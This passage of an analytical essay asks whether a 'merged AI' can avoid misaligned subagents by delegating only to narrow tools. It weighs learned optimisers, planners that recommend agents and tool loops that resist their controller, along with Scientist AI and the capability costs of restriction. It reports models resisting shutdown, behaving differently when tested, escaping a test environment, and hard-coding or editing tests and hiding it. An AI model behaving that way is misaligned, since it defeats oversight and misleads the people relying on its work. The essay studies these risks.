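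Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical arguments, and they were confident that no system of 2019 contained a dangerous learned optimiser. The more recent evidence concerns behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone asked for this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task, and others in which models noticed they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas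 and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The misbehaviour was reliably absent only when a model faced neither.

All of this evidence comes from general-purpose models, which train on an enormous range of text and tasks and so have a very large N in the formula. The experiments show that training can produce aims that nobody specified, but they don't show that this would happen in a program that has only ever tested solar panels. They also don't show that the models contain a search, because that depends on how a network computes, which can't be inferred from its behavior.

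Drexler allows a single general model to fill every role in an open agency. This would save effort, but the evidence counts against doing it in a merged AI. The AI would lose most of the protection that comes from a small N, because its welding program, for example, would be a narrow use of a network trained on everything.

### Plans that recommend an agent

A planning tool could introduce a subagent without having any goal of its own. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls, the best plans will use those resources most effectively. The tool is itself one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anything else the owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

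Following a tool's plan could create an agent even if that step isn't explicit in the plan. The plan might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or it might create an agent as a side effect of something more complicated. It might also lead the owner to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect as creating an agent.

Suppose the refinery's planner compares two plans. In the first, the centre issues 200 tasks and handles every surprise itself, with a predicted output of 900 tonnes of nickel a year. In the second, the centre installs a copy of the planner on the asteroid with instructions to produce as much nickel as possible, with a predicted output of 1,100 tonnes. A planner that scores plans by tonnage will rank the second one higher because the score leaves out the agency costs of running a subagent.

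Armstrong adds that a tool might be motivated to conceal this part of its plan, depending on how its preferences were programmed. His main argument doesn't establish that. A planner that learned an objective in training might have a reason to hide something, but then the problem would be the learned objective.

One commenter objected that a tool with a finite instruction wouldn't do any of this. If the instruction is to make a million paperclips and stop, then creating an agent that goes on making paperclips would be disobedient. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" only stops the tool, and its plan may still create an agent. Another comment imagined a machine with two modules that is ordered to solve today's problem as cheaply as possible. It sells the module it doesn't need on eBay, because the order doesn't mention tomorrow's problem. This shows what can happen when a tool's plans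 can use the tool itself as a resource.

Armstrong's argument seems weaker inside a merged AI. He was considering an owner who has nothing else as capable as the tool, whereas the merged AI is already a capable agent with the right goal. A second agent would add only what the centre is short of, mainly time and a presence on the asteroid. The centre can also forbid plans that use the planner's own code.

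The centre would find it harder to exclude agents that a plan orders from the development service. An "adaptive controller for site 4" on a parts list could be a thermostat or something like the refinery keeper, and the centre would have to test the controller to find out.

### Loops of harmless tools

The centre needed eight messages to deal with the ice under the furnace wall. To send fewer next time, it might connect some of the tools directly. Each morning the furnace log goes to the planner, which returns the change that would raise output most. A scheduling tool turns the change into tasks, the construction tools carry them out, and the next morning's log goes back to the planner. Every tool still has a narrow task and stops when it has finished. But the loop as a whole keeps producing nickel by whatever means its tools provide, just as the refinery keeper did.

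Then the centre starts cutting the refinery's power one day in ten because the telescopes need it. The planner finds that output falls on those days and recommends a bank of batteries. The next time the centre cuts the power, the batteries keep the furnace on. Nobody trained any of these tools to resist the centre, and anyone who inspected the planner would find that it correctly answers the question it receives.

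The loop can also keep running after the centre no longer wants its output. If the planner reads a target of 900 tonnes of nickel from a file, the tools will keep working towards that target after the centre stops wanting nickel. The system is then pursuing a goal the merged AI doesn't share, even though every part is following its instructions.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger for an AI that only makes predictions. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. If the user also feeds in new observations, the combined system becomes aware of its situation. They think dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act on the world). In the refinery, the planner supplies intelligence,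 the construction tools supply affordances, and a number in a file serves as the goal.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the safety of separate models doesn't carry over to a system made of them. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then as pairs of copies in which one could delegate to the other. For four of the six models, the pair fully completed more of the tasks than the single model did. The delegating copy was also under extra pressure to complete the tasks, which may explain part of the increase. The experiment tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about goals.

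A merged AI could put the same limits on a loop as on a tool. If the loop shuts down after 30 days unless the centre renews it, it can't outlast its purpose by more than a month. The loop could also have a budget and a list of what it may change. The batteries are harder to prevent, because they look like an ordinary improvement. Whoever writes the list has to realise in advance that stored power weakens the centre's control over the furnace.

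### Services tuned to local measures

In the discussion under Dai's post on economies of scale, Rohin Shah remarked that comprehensive AI services would probably have principal-agent problems between them, because each service is optimised for its own task. Dai agreed. The score that a developer uses to tune a service can affect it much as a wage affects a human worker, even if the service has no goals and so no interests of its own to pursue at the principal's expense.

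Rauba and colleagues give an example with one task. A mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. If the miner does, he finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise. If he doesn't, the probabilities are reversed. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard, and with the wage set at zero the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner expects to earn about $33 more by working hard than by not. If that makes the effort worthwhile, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus works well because the owner can measure the gold he wants.

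The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model in 1991 of jobs in which the principal can measure only some of what it wants. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. A stronger reward for an easily measured task therefore draws effort away from the rest, so the principal may do best with a weak reward for that task, or none.

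Suppose a smelting service has 100 hours of machine time, and spends a hours on producing nickel and b hours on maintaining the furnace lining. The value to the merged AI is

V = 3√a + 4√b

which is greatest when a = 36 and b = 64, for a total of 18 + 32 = 50. Nickel is easy to weigh, while damage to the lining may not show for years. If the merged AI tunes the service on nickel alone, the service spends all 100 hours on nickel and V falls to 30.

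A rough measure of the lining helps a little. If it picks up a quarter of the lining's true value, tuning maximises 3√a + √b, the service spends 90 hours on nickel and 10 on the lining, and V is about 41. If the merged AI had split the time evenly instead of tuning the service, V would have been 49.5. An even split is close to the best one here, so the example favours not tuning, but it shows that tuning on a poor measure can be worse than not tuning.

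A merged AI has some advantages over an employer. Holmström and Milgrom's workers dislike risk, which makes rewards based on noisy measures expensive, but a tool has no such dislike. Copies of a service should also behave more consistently than a succession of employees, so once the centre has found out how badly one copy neglects the lining, it can correct all of them. It could also write the 36 and 64 hours into the task, but then it has to work out the right split itself, which it may have set up the service to avoid.

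Software developers have already met this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it changed the tests, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. The refinery's development service could fail in the same way, because it stops when a welding program passes its test cases. The centre could hold back some of the cases to expose a program that only returns stored answers, and keep all of them where the service can't edit them.

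The model may have returned the expected values only because the score was a bad measure of good programming. But some users also reported that the model hid its hard-coded answers in other files. The hiding is harder to explain this way, unless training had also rewarded cheating that nobody noticed.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The main constructive reply to these worries is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues that would explain and estimate but never act. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. In their 2025 description, one component generates theories about what causes the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the centre asks whether a furnace wall at site 4 will last ten years, the answer is a number such as 0.93. For a given set of data and starting assumptions,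 only one number is correct, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have.

The 2026 paper's explanation of how training would keep hidden aims out begins with the data. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up the writers' motives along with their vocabulary. Scientist AI's training data would instead record most text as something that somebody said. "The surveyor reported that site 4 is stable" is an observation, while "site 4 is stable" is a hypothesis that might explain it. Other explanations are that the surveyor was careless or wanted the contract. The predictor would therefore learn to explain the surveyor's motives, and there would be no reason for it to imitate them.

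The training would be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in it rewards a predictor for what happens when people use its predictions. The data are fixed before training begins. Suppose the merged AI trained ten critics, tried all of them in the refinery and kept the one whose reports led to the most nickel. It would be selecting for influence over the refinery, even if it only meant to select for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues rule this out. They allow later observations to enter the data for a future training run, but not to be used to choose between the current candidates. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

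Bengio and colleagues give a small example of what invariance excludes. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast affects the odds of each direction. Left and right are equivalent in everything the predictor has learned, so its forecasts must be mirror images around zero. If a forecast pushes the marker right at +1, the corresponding forecast must push it left at −1. A predictor that steered the marker to +5 would push it right from both places, so invariance excludes it. Invariance still allows a predictor that steers the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are.

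The central safety result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set threshold, even with a safety check that withholds any answer predicted to be too harmful. The check uses the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor has to keep underestimating the harm. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar training error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

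Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would take very many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a safety check on a mental-health chatbot that has to go wrong 100 times for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10^−20,000. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

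Independence is doubtful, though, because a single mechanism, such as a learned optimiser, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If training favours compact solutions, it might find such an optimiser much more often than chance would suggest. Bengio and colleagues reply that the optimiser would still have to give many wrong answers about harm, which training penalises, and that nothing in training points towards the harm itself. Their reply makes a hidden optimiser less likely, but how much less depends on C and R, neither of which, they say, can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

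Self-fulfilling forecasts are a separate problem. If the centre is told that site 4 will fail, it may stop maintaining the site, which then fails, whereas if it is told that the site will hold, it may keep up the repairs and the site holds. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't settle which to give. In the 2026 design, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. The 2025 paper also suggests asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence.

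The predictor might also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. The design makes it write out its reasoning in ordinary language and checks the probability of each step. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since a network may represent things it can't express in words.

A merged AI could use such a predictor to assess drill sites and criticise plans, but not to weld a furnace wall. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the old risks. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, which would also need independent verification and controls on operation. The design is also unfinished. Its accuracy claims apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't give a finished procedure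 for doing so. The safety result covers a single predictor and leaves open what happens when several interact, so it offers little protection against the loop that led to the battery purchase.

### What an inspection could find

Goals diverge when a learned optimiser's objective extends beyond its task, or when a loop keeps the furnace running against the centre's wishes. The planner that recommends a subagent has only made an error, because its score left out a drawback. Divergence would come later, if the centre built the subagent and it began to pursue a different goal. The service's neglect of the furnace lining is also an error, mostly by the merged AI, which chose the measure. The neglect would become divergence if the service started looking for ways to protect its score, such as tampering with the scales that weigh the nickel.

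A merged AI that can inspect its own parts should find loops fairly easily, provided it looks at the connections as well as the tools. It will miss every loop if it only inspects the tools one at a time. With 600 connections, it can list all the loops that don't pass through the centre in a fraction of a second. Many of these will be harmless, like the feedback loop in a thermostat. The ones to worry about contain a planner and have no expiry date.

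It can also read a plan before acting on it, which catches any plan that openly proposes a subagent. A disguised subagent takes more work to catch, because the centre has to test the components that the plan would build. Inspection helps least with the neglected lining, because the service is doing exactly what its score rewards and there is nothing strange inside it to find. The merged AI has to look at the results instead, perhaps by shutting down a few furnaces each year and examining the linings.

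Learned optimisers are the hardest case. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues noted that nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser, and that people could understand very little of what goes on inside a neural network. A merged AI might do better if its founders had methods for isolating each other's values, because the same methods might reveal an objective inside a welding program. Otherwise it may understand its tools no better than people do, and would have to rely on keeping their tasks narrow.

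## What the restriction costs in capability

Keeping tasks narrow makes a merged AI's tools less likely to acquire goals, but it may also make them worse at their work. A tool that stops to report something unexpected gets less done than a subagent that deals with it. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools also learn and reason less well than agents, because an agent can choose what to learn from.

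### Why an agent might think better

An agent can always decline to act and just report its answer, as a tool would, so it does at least as well as the tool, and better where acting helps. Gwern says this holds if the agent has enough data to learn where acting is useless and enough time left to make up for what it loses by exploring.

A merged AI would need a third condition, that the agent declines to act whenever declining is best for the merged AI. A subagent whose goal has diverged might choose not to behave like a tool even though it could. So the argument compares what tools and agents can do, but leaves out agency costs.

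The claim about learning is based on the fact that some data are much more useful to learn from than others. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from a second cat than from a hundredth dog. Gwern also imagines a dataset of random movements by a robot arm, which would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the dataset could never learn to grip anything. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those records.

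Gwern admits that a system that makes more of its own choices is harder to build, can need much more computing to train, and uses some of its data on learning how to choose. But he expects the advantage of this flexibility to grow as computers get faster and problems get harder.

### Two smelting methods

Suppose the refinery has 100 batches of ore and two smelting methods. Method A produces usable metal 80% of the time and method B 50%, but nobody knows this at the start. A fixed plan that gives each method 50 batches yields 40 + 25 = 65 usable batches on average.

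An adaptive plan tries each method on 10 batches and then uses whichever did better for the other 80. The first 20 batches yield 13 on average. Method A comes out ahead about 92% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties, so the other 80 yield

80 × (0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.5) ≈ 62

for a total of about 75. Someone who knew the right method from the start would get 80, so the adaptive plan recovers two-thirds of what the fixed plan loses.

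A system can also learn more from a given number of trials if it can choose which ones to run. Suppose the merged AI is estimating how much two drill sites differ in average nickel content. Single readings have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point at the first site and 4 at the second. With n₁ and n₂ readings, the variance of the estimated difference is 1/n₁ + 16/n₂. Splitting 100 readings evenly gives a variance of 0.34. Taking 20 at the first site and 80 at the second gives 0.25, which an even split would need 136 readings to match. But the surveyor can choose this split only after seeing how much the first few readings vary at each site.

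The savings can be much larger. Suppose a surveyor needs an ore's melting point to the nearest degree within a range of 1,000 degrees. It could test every degree, or it could repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and discard the half that the result rules out, which takes 10 tests. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result, in which the number of examples a learner needs grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε if it picks the examples itself, where ε is the error rate it will accept.

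### Who has to make the choice

These examples show that adapting is valuable, but they don't show that the merged AI needs a subagent. "Try each method on 10 batches, then use the better one for the other 80" is a fixed local rule that the centre can write in advance. A tool can follow it and stop after the hundredth batch. Such a tool is somewhat more agent-like than the sorting routine, since it would switch to method B if B did better in the trial. But it responds only to the success rates of the two methods, and it has no goal that extends past the hundredth batch.

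Gwern uses "agent" more broadly than a merged AI would. He counts a network as taking actions when it decides which part of an image to examine closely, or how long to keep working on a hard question. He also includes the choice of training examples and the design of new networks, as well as experiments in the outside world. A merged AI can allow most of this under the tool-only restriction. A planner may decide for itself how to divide up its two hours of computing, because the decision affects nothing outside the task. The centre can choose the training data, or give a development service the task of finding the most informative examples. Even AlphaGo's self-play could take place inside a development service, which would return a finished network that no longer learns. (Training of this kind may produce learned optimisers, so it isn't free of risk.)

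The tools that Gwern criticises answer questions for people, who then decide what to do. His example of how this arrangement can get worse over time is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first the humans helped a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The centre of a merged AI should be at least as capable as its tools, so it wouldn't become the weaker partner, though it could still be slow or overloaded.

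A merged AI is already an agent. When it benefits from choosing its own experiments, its centre can choose them, as long as the centre has the same information as the tool on the asteroid. The restriction therefore reduces capability on work where a good choice depends on details available only to the delegate.

### Knowledge on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for leaving such decisions to the person on the spot. His 1945 essay mainly responded to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information, because much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words, and a report may be out of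 date by the time it arrives.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether powerful AI would remove this obstacle. They divide it into two limits: local knowledge may be impossible to transfer, and a centre that receives it may be unable to process it all.

Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. Each of them can put effort into the business, and has more reason to do so when ownership gives them a stronger claim on the results. If knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes can't leave the manager's head, the manager should own the café, because the headquarters can't make good use of it alone. If the knowledge can move, it can be better for the headquarters to own everything. A sufficient condition is

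λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of cafés and K is the number the headquarters can process. λ is how many times more an extra unit of effort is worth when the headquarters directs the cafés together. α is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could get without the headquarters.

With 11 cafés and α = 0.5, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6, if the headquarters can process all 11. If it can process only 4, λ has to be above 4.4.

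The α in this formula reflects the fact that managers work harder when they would keep something if they fell out with the chain. The parts of a merged AI don't bargain with the centre over their share, so α can be set to zero, and the condition becomes λ > N/K. With 11 sites, any benefit from coordination then justifies central decisions if the centre can process all the sites, but λ has to exceed 2.75 if it can process only 4. So in a merged AI the case for local decisions depends mostly on how much the centre can process.

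Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is loosening both limits. It can turn skills that people never wrote down into data, and a single model can now read a thousand pages or more at once. They also describe a firm that came close to a tool-only restriction in the 1980s. The headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a program that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. According to co-founder Debbi Fields, the shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

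They still see reasons for an economy run entirely by AIs to leave some decisions to local systems. Signals take time to travel, links can fail, and nobody can list every contingency in advance, partly because the machines themselves add new ones. Local decisions may also be better in periods of turbulence or innovation. But they expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as communication and AI improve, and they expect much more centralisation overall.

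### What the centre doesn't know to ask for

A merged AI has an easier problem than Hayek's planners in one way, because a tool can send the centre a copy of its whole network, including skills it couldn't describe in a report. A shopkeeper can't copy his skills this way. The harder problem is the volume of data. If a drill on an asteroid takes 1,000 readings a second and its link to the centre carries 10, then 99% of the readings stay on the asteroid. The drill can store them for later, but the centre has to know which ones to request.

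Suppose a slight change in the drill's vibration means that there is platinum a few metres to the left. The centre wanted nickel, so it asked only for temperature and resistance. However intelligent the centre is, it can't use a vibration reading it never receives. A subagent with the goal of finding valuable metals might have noticed the change and drilled a test hole.

The merged AI could have the drill report whatever its model of the rock predicted least well. This would catch many useful surprises without giving the drill a goal. But most of the surprises would be worthless, and the drill would miss some valuable things that the model had predicted. For example, it wouldn't report an expected layer of ordinary clay, even if the refinery had run out of furnace lining and needed the clay to make more.

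A better filter would include a description of what the merged AI values. Its only job could be to rank the readings by their likely importance to the centre, just as a planner can work with a target set by someone else. This would provide much of a subagent's judgement at the asteroid, while the centre would still make the decisions. But a filter with so much information about the merged AI's aims no longer has a narrow task, so it is more likely to contain a learned optimiser.

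The merged AI therefore has a tradeoff between capability and safety even if it never hands over a goal. The tradeoff is mild for routine production, because the centre learns after a few months which readings matter. It is much worse for exploration, where the useful detail may be one nobody has seen before, and worst when the opportunity also disappears before the centre can go back and look.

### How much of the intelligence is agency

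The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. His disagreement with Gwern is about where an AI's intelligence comes from. He argues that it comes mostly from training on a fixed body of data, because that is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. A large model might take 3.6 trillion training steps, and it couldn't take that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. (At one second per action, taken one after another, this would last more than 100,000 years.)

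His example is a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. In his account, predicting text used about 99.9% of the computing, and the further training and instructions that turn the predictor into a trader are a small addition. He calls the predictor an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the intelligence for whatever system uses it.

If Barak is right, the tool-only restriction should reduce a merged AI's capability only a little. Its tools could be large predictors with no goals, and the centre could supply the small amount of agency needed. But training that uses a small share of the computing can still add a lot of capability. AlphaGo already played like a professional after learning from human games, and self-play still improved it enormously. Barak's figure also describes models of the GPT-4 generation, and developers have since put more of their computing into training by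 trial and error.

The fixed data also reflect many choices that agents have already made. A model that learns chemistry from journals benefits from experiments that chemists chose because they expected to learn from them. This makes Barak's argument strongest in fields with a long written record. Nobody has written about the inside of a newly discovered asteroid, so a tool used to study it depends on whoever chooses the next measurement.

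Barak's approach also conflicts with the advice to keep tools narrow, because the predictor trains on everything. One critic of his argument replied that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent. A merged AI could avoid this by training each tool only on its own task, but it would then lose most of the capability that the general predictor provides. "Tool-only" can thus mean either narrow uses of a general network or narrow networks throughout, and the second loses much more capability.

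### Drexler's claim that services lose little

Drexler argues that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" over comprehensive AI services. People value an AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every skill. A general agent that matched the services would need all their skills and the same means of coordinating them, so combining them in one opaque system saves no work. He concludes that services solve a range of problems without sacrificing efficiency or generality.

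He also has an argument about learning that runs against Gwern's. If N self-driving cars send their experience to one training centre, the centre gathers experience N times as fast as a single car would, and the cost of training per car falls to 1/N. A merged AI with 1,000 furnaces could do the same. Suppose that a certain crack appears once in 10,000 days of operation. A furnace that learned only from itself would wait about 27 years to see one, on average, while the centre would see one every 10 days and could send all the furnaces an improved program. For problems that many sites share, tools with central learning should beat a thousand subagents that each learn alone. (Subagents could pool their experience too, but this wouldn't depend on their having goals.)

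Pooling helps less with whatever is peculiar to one site, and the centre can only learn from what the furnaces record. Drexler compares services with a single agent that rewrites itself, but his services include stable agents with bounded tasks, which the tool-only restriction excludes. Even if he is right that services can match that agent, a system with no subagents might not.

One of his arguments for safety also suggests that tools will be less likely to notice anything outside their instructions. He expects that optimising a component for a bounded task will remove any modelling or search that doesn't serve the task, so that it has no spare time to "daydream about world domination". The same optimisation would also remove the modelling needed to work out whether the vibration in the drill means platinum.

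### Experiments with language models

Language models now allow some direct comparisons between fixed procedures and agents, although these systems are much weaker than a merged AI would be. An early example is Agentless, a software-repair program released in 2024. It used a language model to find the likely fault, write several possible repairs and help test them, in an order the programmers had fixed. Agentless competed well with open-source agents of the time that chose their own next steps. But the models of 2024 often got lost in long tasks, so the fixed order may have helped by preventing mistakes that a better model wouldn't make.

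In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent, Claude Opus 4, sent parts of a question to subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal evaluation. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found the answer by splitting the task into smaller searches, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

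The board-member question can be divided into tasks such as "list the directors of this company and stop". A merged AI could give these to tools, so the result isn't much evidence for handing over goals. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that they use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and are less effective when the parts of a job depend closely on each other, as in programming.

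If extra computing explains most of the gain from using a team of agents, the gain should shrink when a single agent gets the same amount. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of this with questions that require connecting several facts. The experiment covered three families of models and five ways of organising a team, including debates and splitting the question into parts. With equal budgets for reasoning, the single agent did at least as well as the teams, except when its ability to use the text in front of it was sufficiently impaired. This exception matters for a merged AI because the centre would have far more to read than these models, although it would also have a much larger memory.

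*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. The agents in a team either worked independently, reported to a central agent, dealt with each other directly or combined these methods. All had the same tools, prompts and computing power. More capable models did better on average under every arrangement, and a team did worse when its form of coordination didn't suit the task. So there is probably no general figure for how much central control reduces capability, even for today's models.

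Coordination also takes computation. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. The figure of eight is probably a poor guide to a merged AI, but a system with thousands of parts would have some version of the same problem, whether the parts were tools or subagents.

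The most detailed comparison is *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 166 tasks from settings such as course administration, online shops and academic research. In the baseline, a single agent used all the software itself. In the alternative, a main agent could also delegate to specialised subagents, which had separate memories and limited access to the software, and returned a short summary. The researchers judged in advance that delegation would help with 89 tasks and wasn't needed for the other 77. The results varied between models, as four of them show.

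| Model | Change in success rate, in percentage points | Change in cost per task | Share of the 77 tasks on which it delegated anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | +10.2 | −$0.40 | 16.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | +10.2 | +$1.00 | 59.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.2 | +$0.10 | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −21.7 | +$4.20 | 93.5% |

The single agent more closely matches a merged AI under the tool-only restriction, because one process has the goal and calls tools directly. The subagents choose their own steps, but only within a limited task, so they have much less freedom than the refinery keeper.

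Access to subagents doesn't seem to give a reliable advantage here. Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases in which the system with subagents succeeded where the single agent failed, or succeeded with fewer steps or at a lower cost, but in 305 of these the main agent hadn't delegated anything. When they gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an ideal plan for what to delegate and when, its success rate on the tasks it delegated was about the same as the single agent's. Where it succeeded, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps but cost roughly three times as much.

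Delegation helped when subagents worked in parallel or kept bulky material out of the main agent's memory. These benefits would probably carry over to a more capable system, but tools can provide both. The memory limit of 128,000 tokens per agent was specific to this experiment, so we can infer little from it about the centre of a merged AI.

The failures are more informative about local knowledge. With subagents, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and in 33 of them an error or an unchecked result passed from one part of the system to the next. In one task about the workload of teaching assistants, a subagent skimmed the data and returned a summary that left out important details. The subagents that wrote the spreadsheet and the emails relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 steps. The single agent had read the data itself and completed the task correctly in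 21 steps.

Tools could fail in the same way, because the centre would also depend on short reports that left out some of what the tools had seen. A subagent that both read the data and wrote the spreadsheet would have avoided the summary. But in all of these tasks the main agent could have read the data itself, as the single agent did, so the comparison can't measure how much capability is lost under central control when the main agent can't read the data. A closer test would hide some of the material from the main agent, limit how much the delegates could report, and compare delegates that may only report with delegates that may act on what they find.

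## What the restriction costs in speed and over distance

When a tool meets something its instructions don't cover, it stops until the centre replies. The reply may be late because the centre has other questions to settle, or because the signal has a long way to travel. A merged AI can reduce the first delay, but the speed of light sets a minimum for the second.

### Waiting for a busy centre

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

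1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Say that a decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the supervisor. A program ten times as fast cuts this to 1.1 seconds, so the firm trades about 1.8 times as fast. Even a program that took no time at all would only double the firm's speed.

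By the same arithmetic, the restriction matters more as tools improve. Suppose a job takes 9 hours of drilling and 1 hour of waiting for the centre. If the drill becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours, more than half of it spent waiting. With a drill a hundred times as fast, the job takes about 1.1 hours, nearly all of it waiting.

The wait also grows with the number of tools. Suppose the centre can settle 100 questions an hour on average, and the questions arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from question to answer is 1/(100 − q) hours, where q is the number of questions that arrive each hour. That is 1.2 minutes at 50 questions an hour, 6 minutes at 90, and an hour at 99, although the centre still spends only 36 seconds on the average question.

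If the centre were twice as fast, the average wait with 99 questions an hour would fall from an hour to about 36 seconds. So a merged AI can avoid most of the queue by keeping plenty of spare capacity. But extra processors don't speed up every step, because some steps need the result of an earlier one. If 5% of the work on a question has to happen in sequence, 100 processors make the centre about 17 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster.

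The merged AI could instead run several copies of the decision-maker and divide the questions among them, but each copy would be a subagent, like the two that might have run the mine and the furnace.

The merged AI might try to avoid this by having each copy answer one question and then erasing the copy. A copy that lasts a few seconds has little time to pursue anything. However, two copies working at the same moment could promise the same spare power to different furnaces. A single process would have to check their answers for conflicts or divide up the power beforehand, and that process would have its own queue. Short-lived copies would probably help a lot when the questions don't affect each other, but much less otherwise.

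The centre could also answer faster by checking less. Gwern describes signs that operational pressure was slowly turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. If the centre approved whatever its planners ranked first, it would have almost no queue, but it would no longer be making the decisions.

### Waiting for the signal

The table gives round-trip delays for light in empty space and leaves out the time the centre takes to answer. One astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.

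| Where the delegate is | Round-trip delay | Exchanges in a day, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| In the same data centre, 300 metres away | 2 microseconds | 43 billion |
| On the other side of the Earth, 20,000 km away | 0.13 seconds | 650,000 |
| 1 AU away | 17 minutes | 86 |
| 10 AU away | 2.8 hours | 8 |
| At the nearest star, over 4 light-years away | 8.5 years | None |

Remote control works only if the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when a command could still help is longer than the round-trip delay plus the time the centre needs to decide. If a crack takes a week to spread through a furnace wall 1 AU away, the centre has time for about 600 exchanges. But if a failed pump will ruin the furnace in ten minutes, the shutdown command will arrive about seven minutes too late.

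This condition applies only to surprises. The centre can predict when an asteroid will pass into shadow and send the commands years ahead. But a surprise may need more than one exchange. Even with the planners and critics next to the centre, responding to the ice under the refinery would take two round trips, one for the drill's report and the order for a new survey, and another for the survey's results and the new construction task. The two trips would take about 33 minutes at 1 AU and 17 years at the nearest star.

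### How far fixed local rules help

A thermostat keeps a room warm without having a goal of its own or contacting anyone. If its sensor distinguishes ten temperatures, a table of ten responses can run it indefinitely, because the right response depends only on the current temperature.

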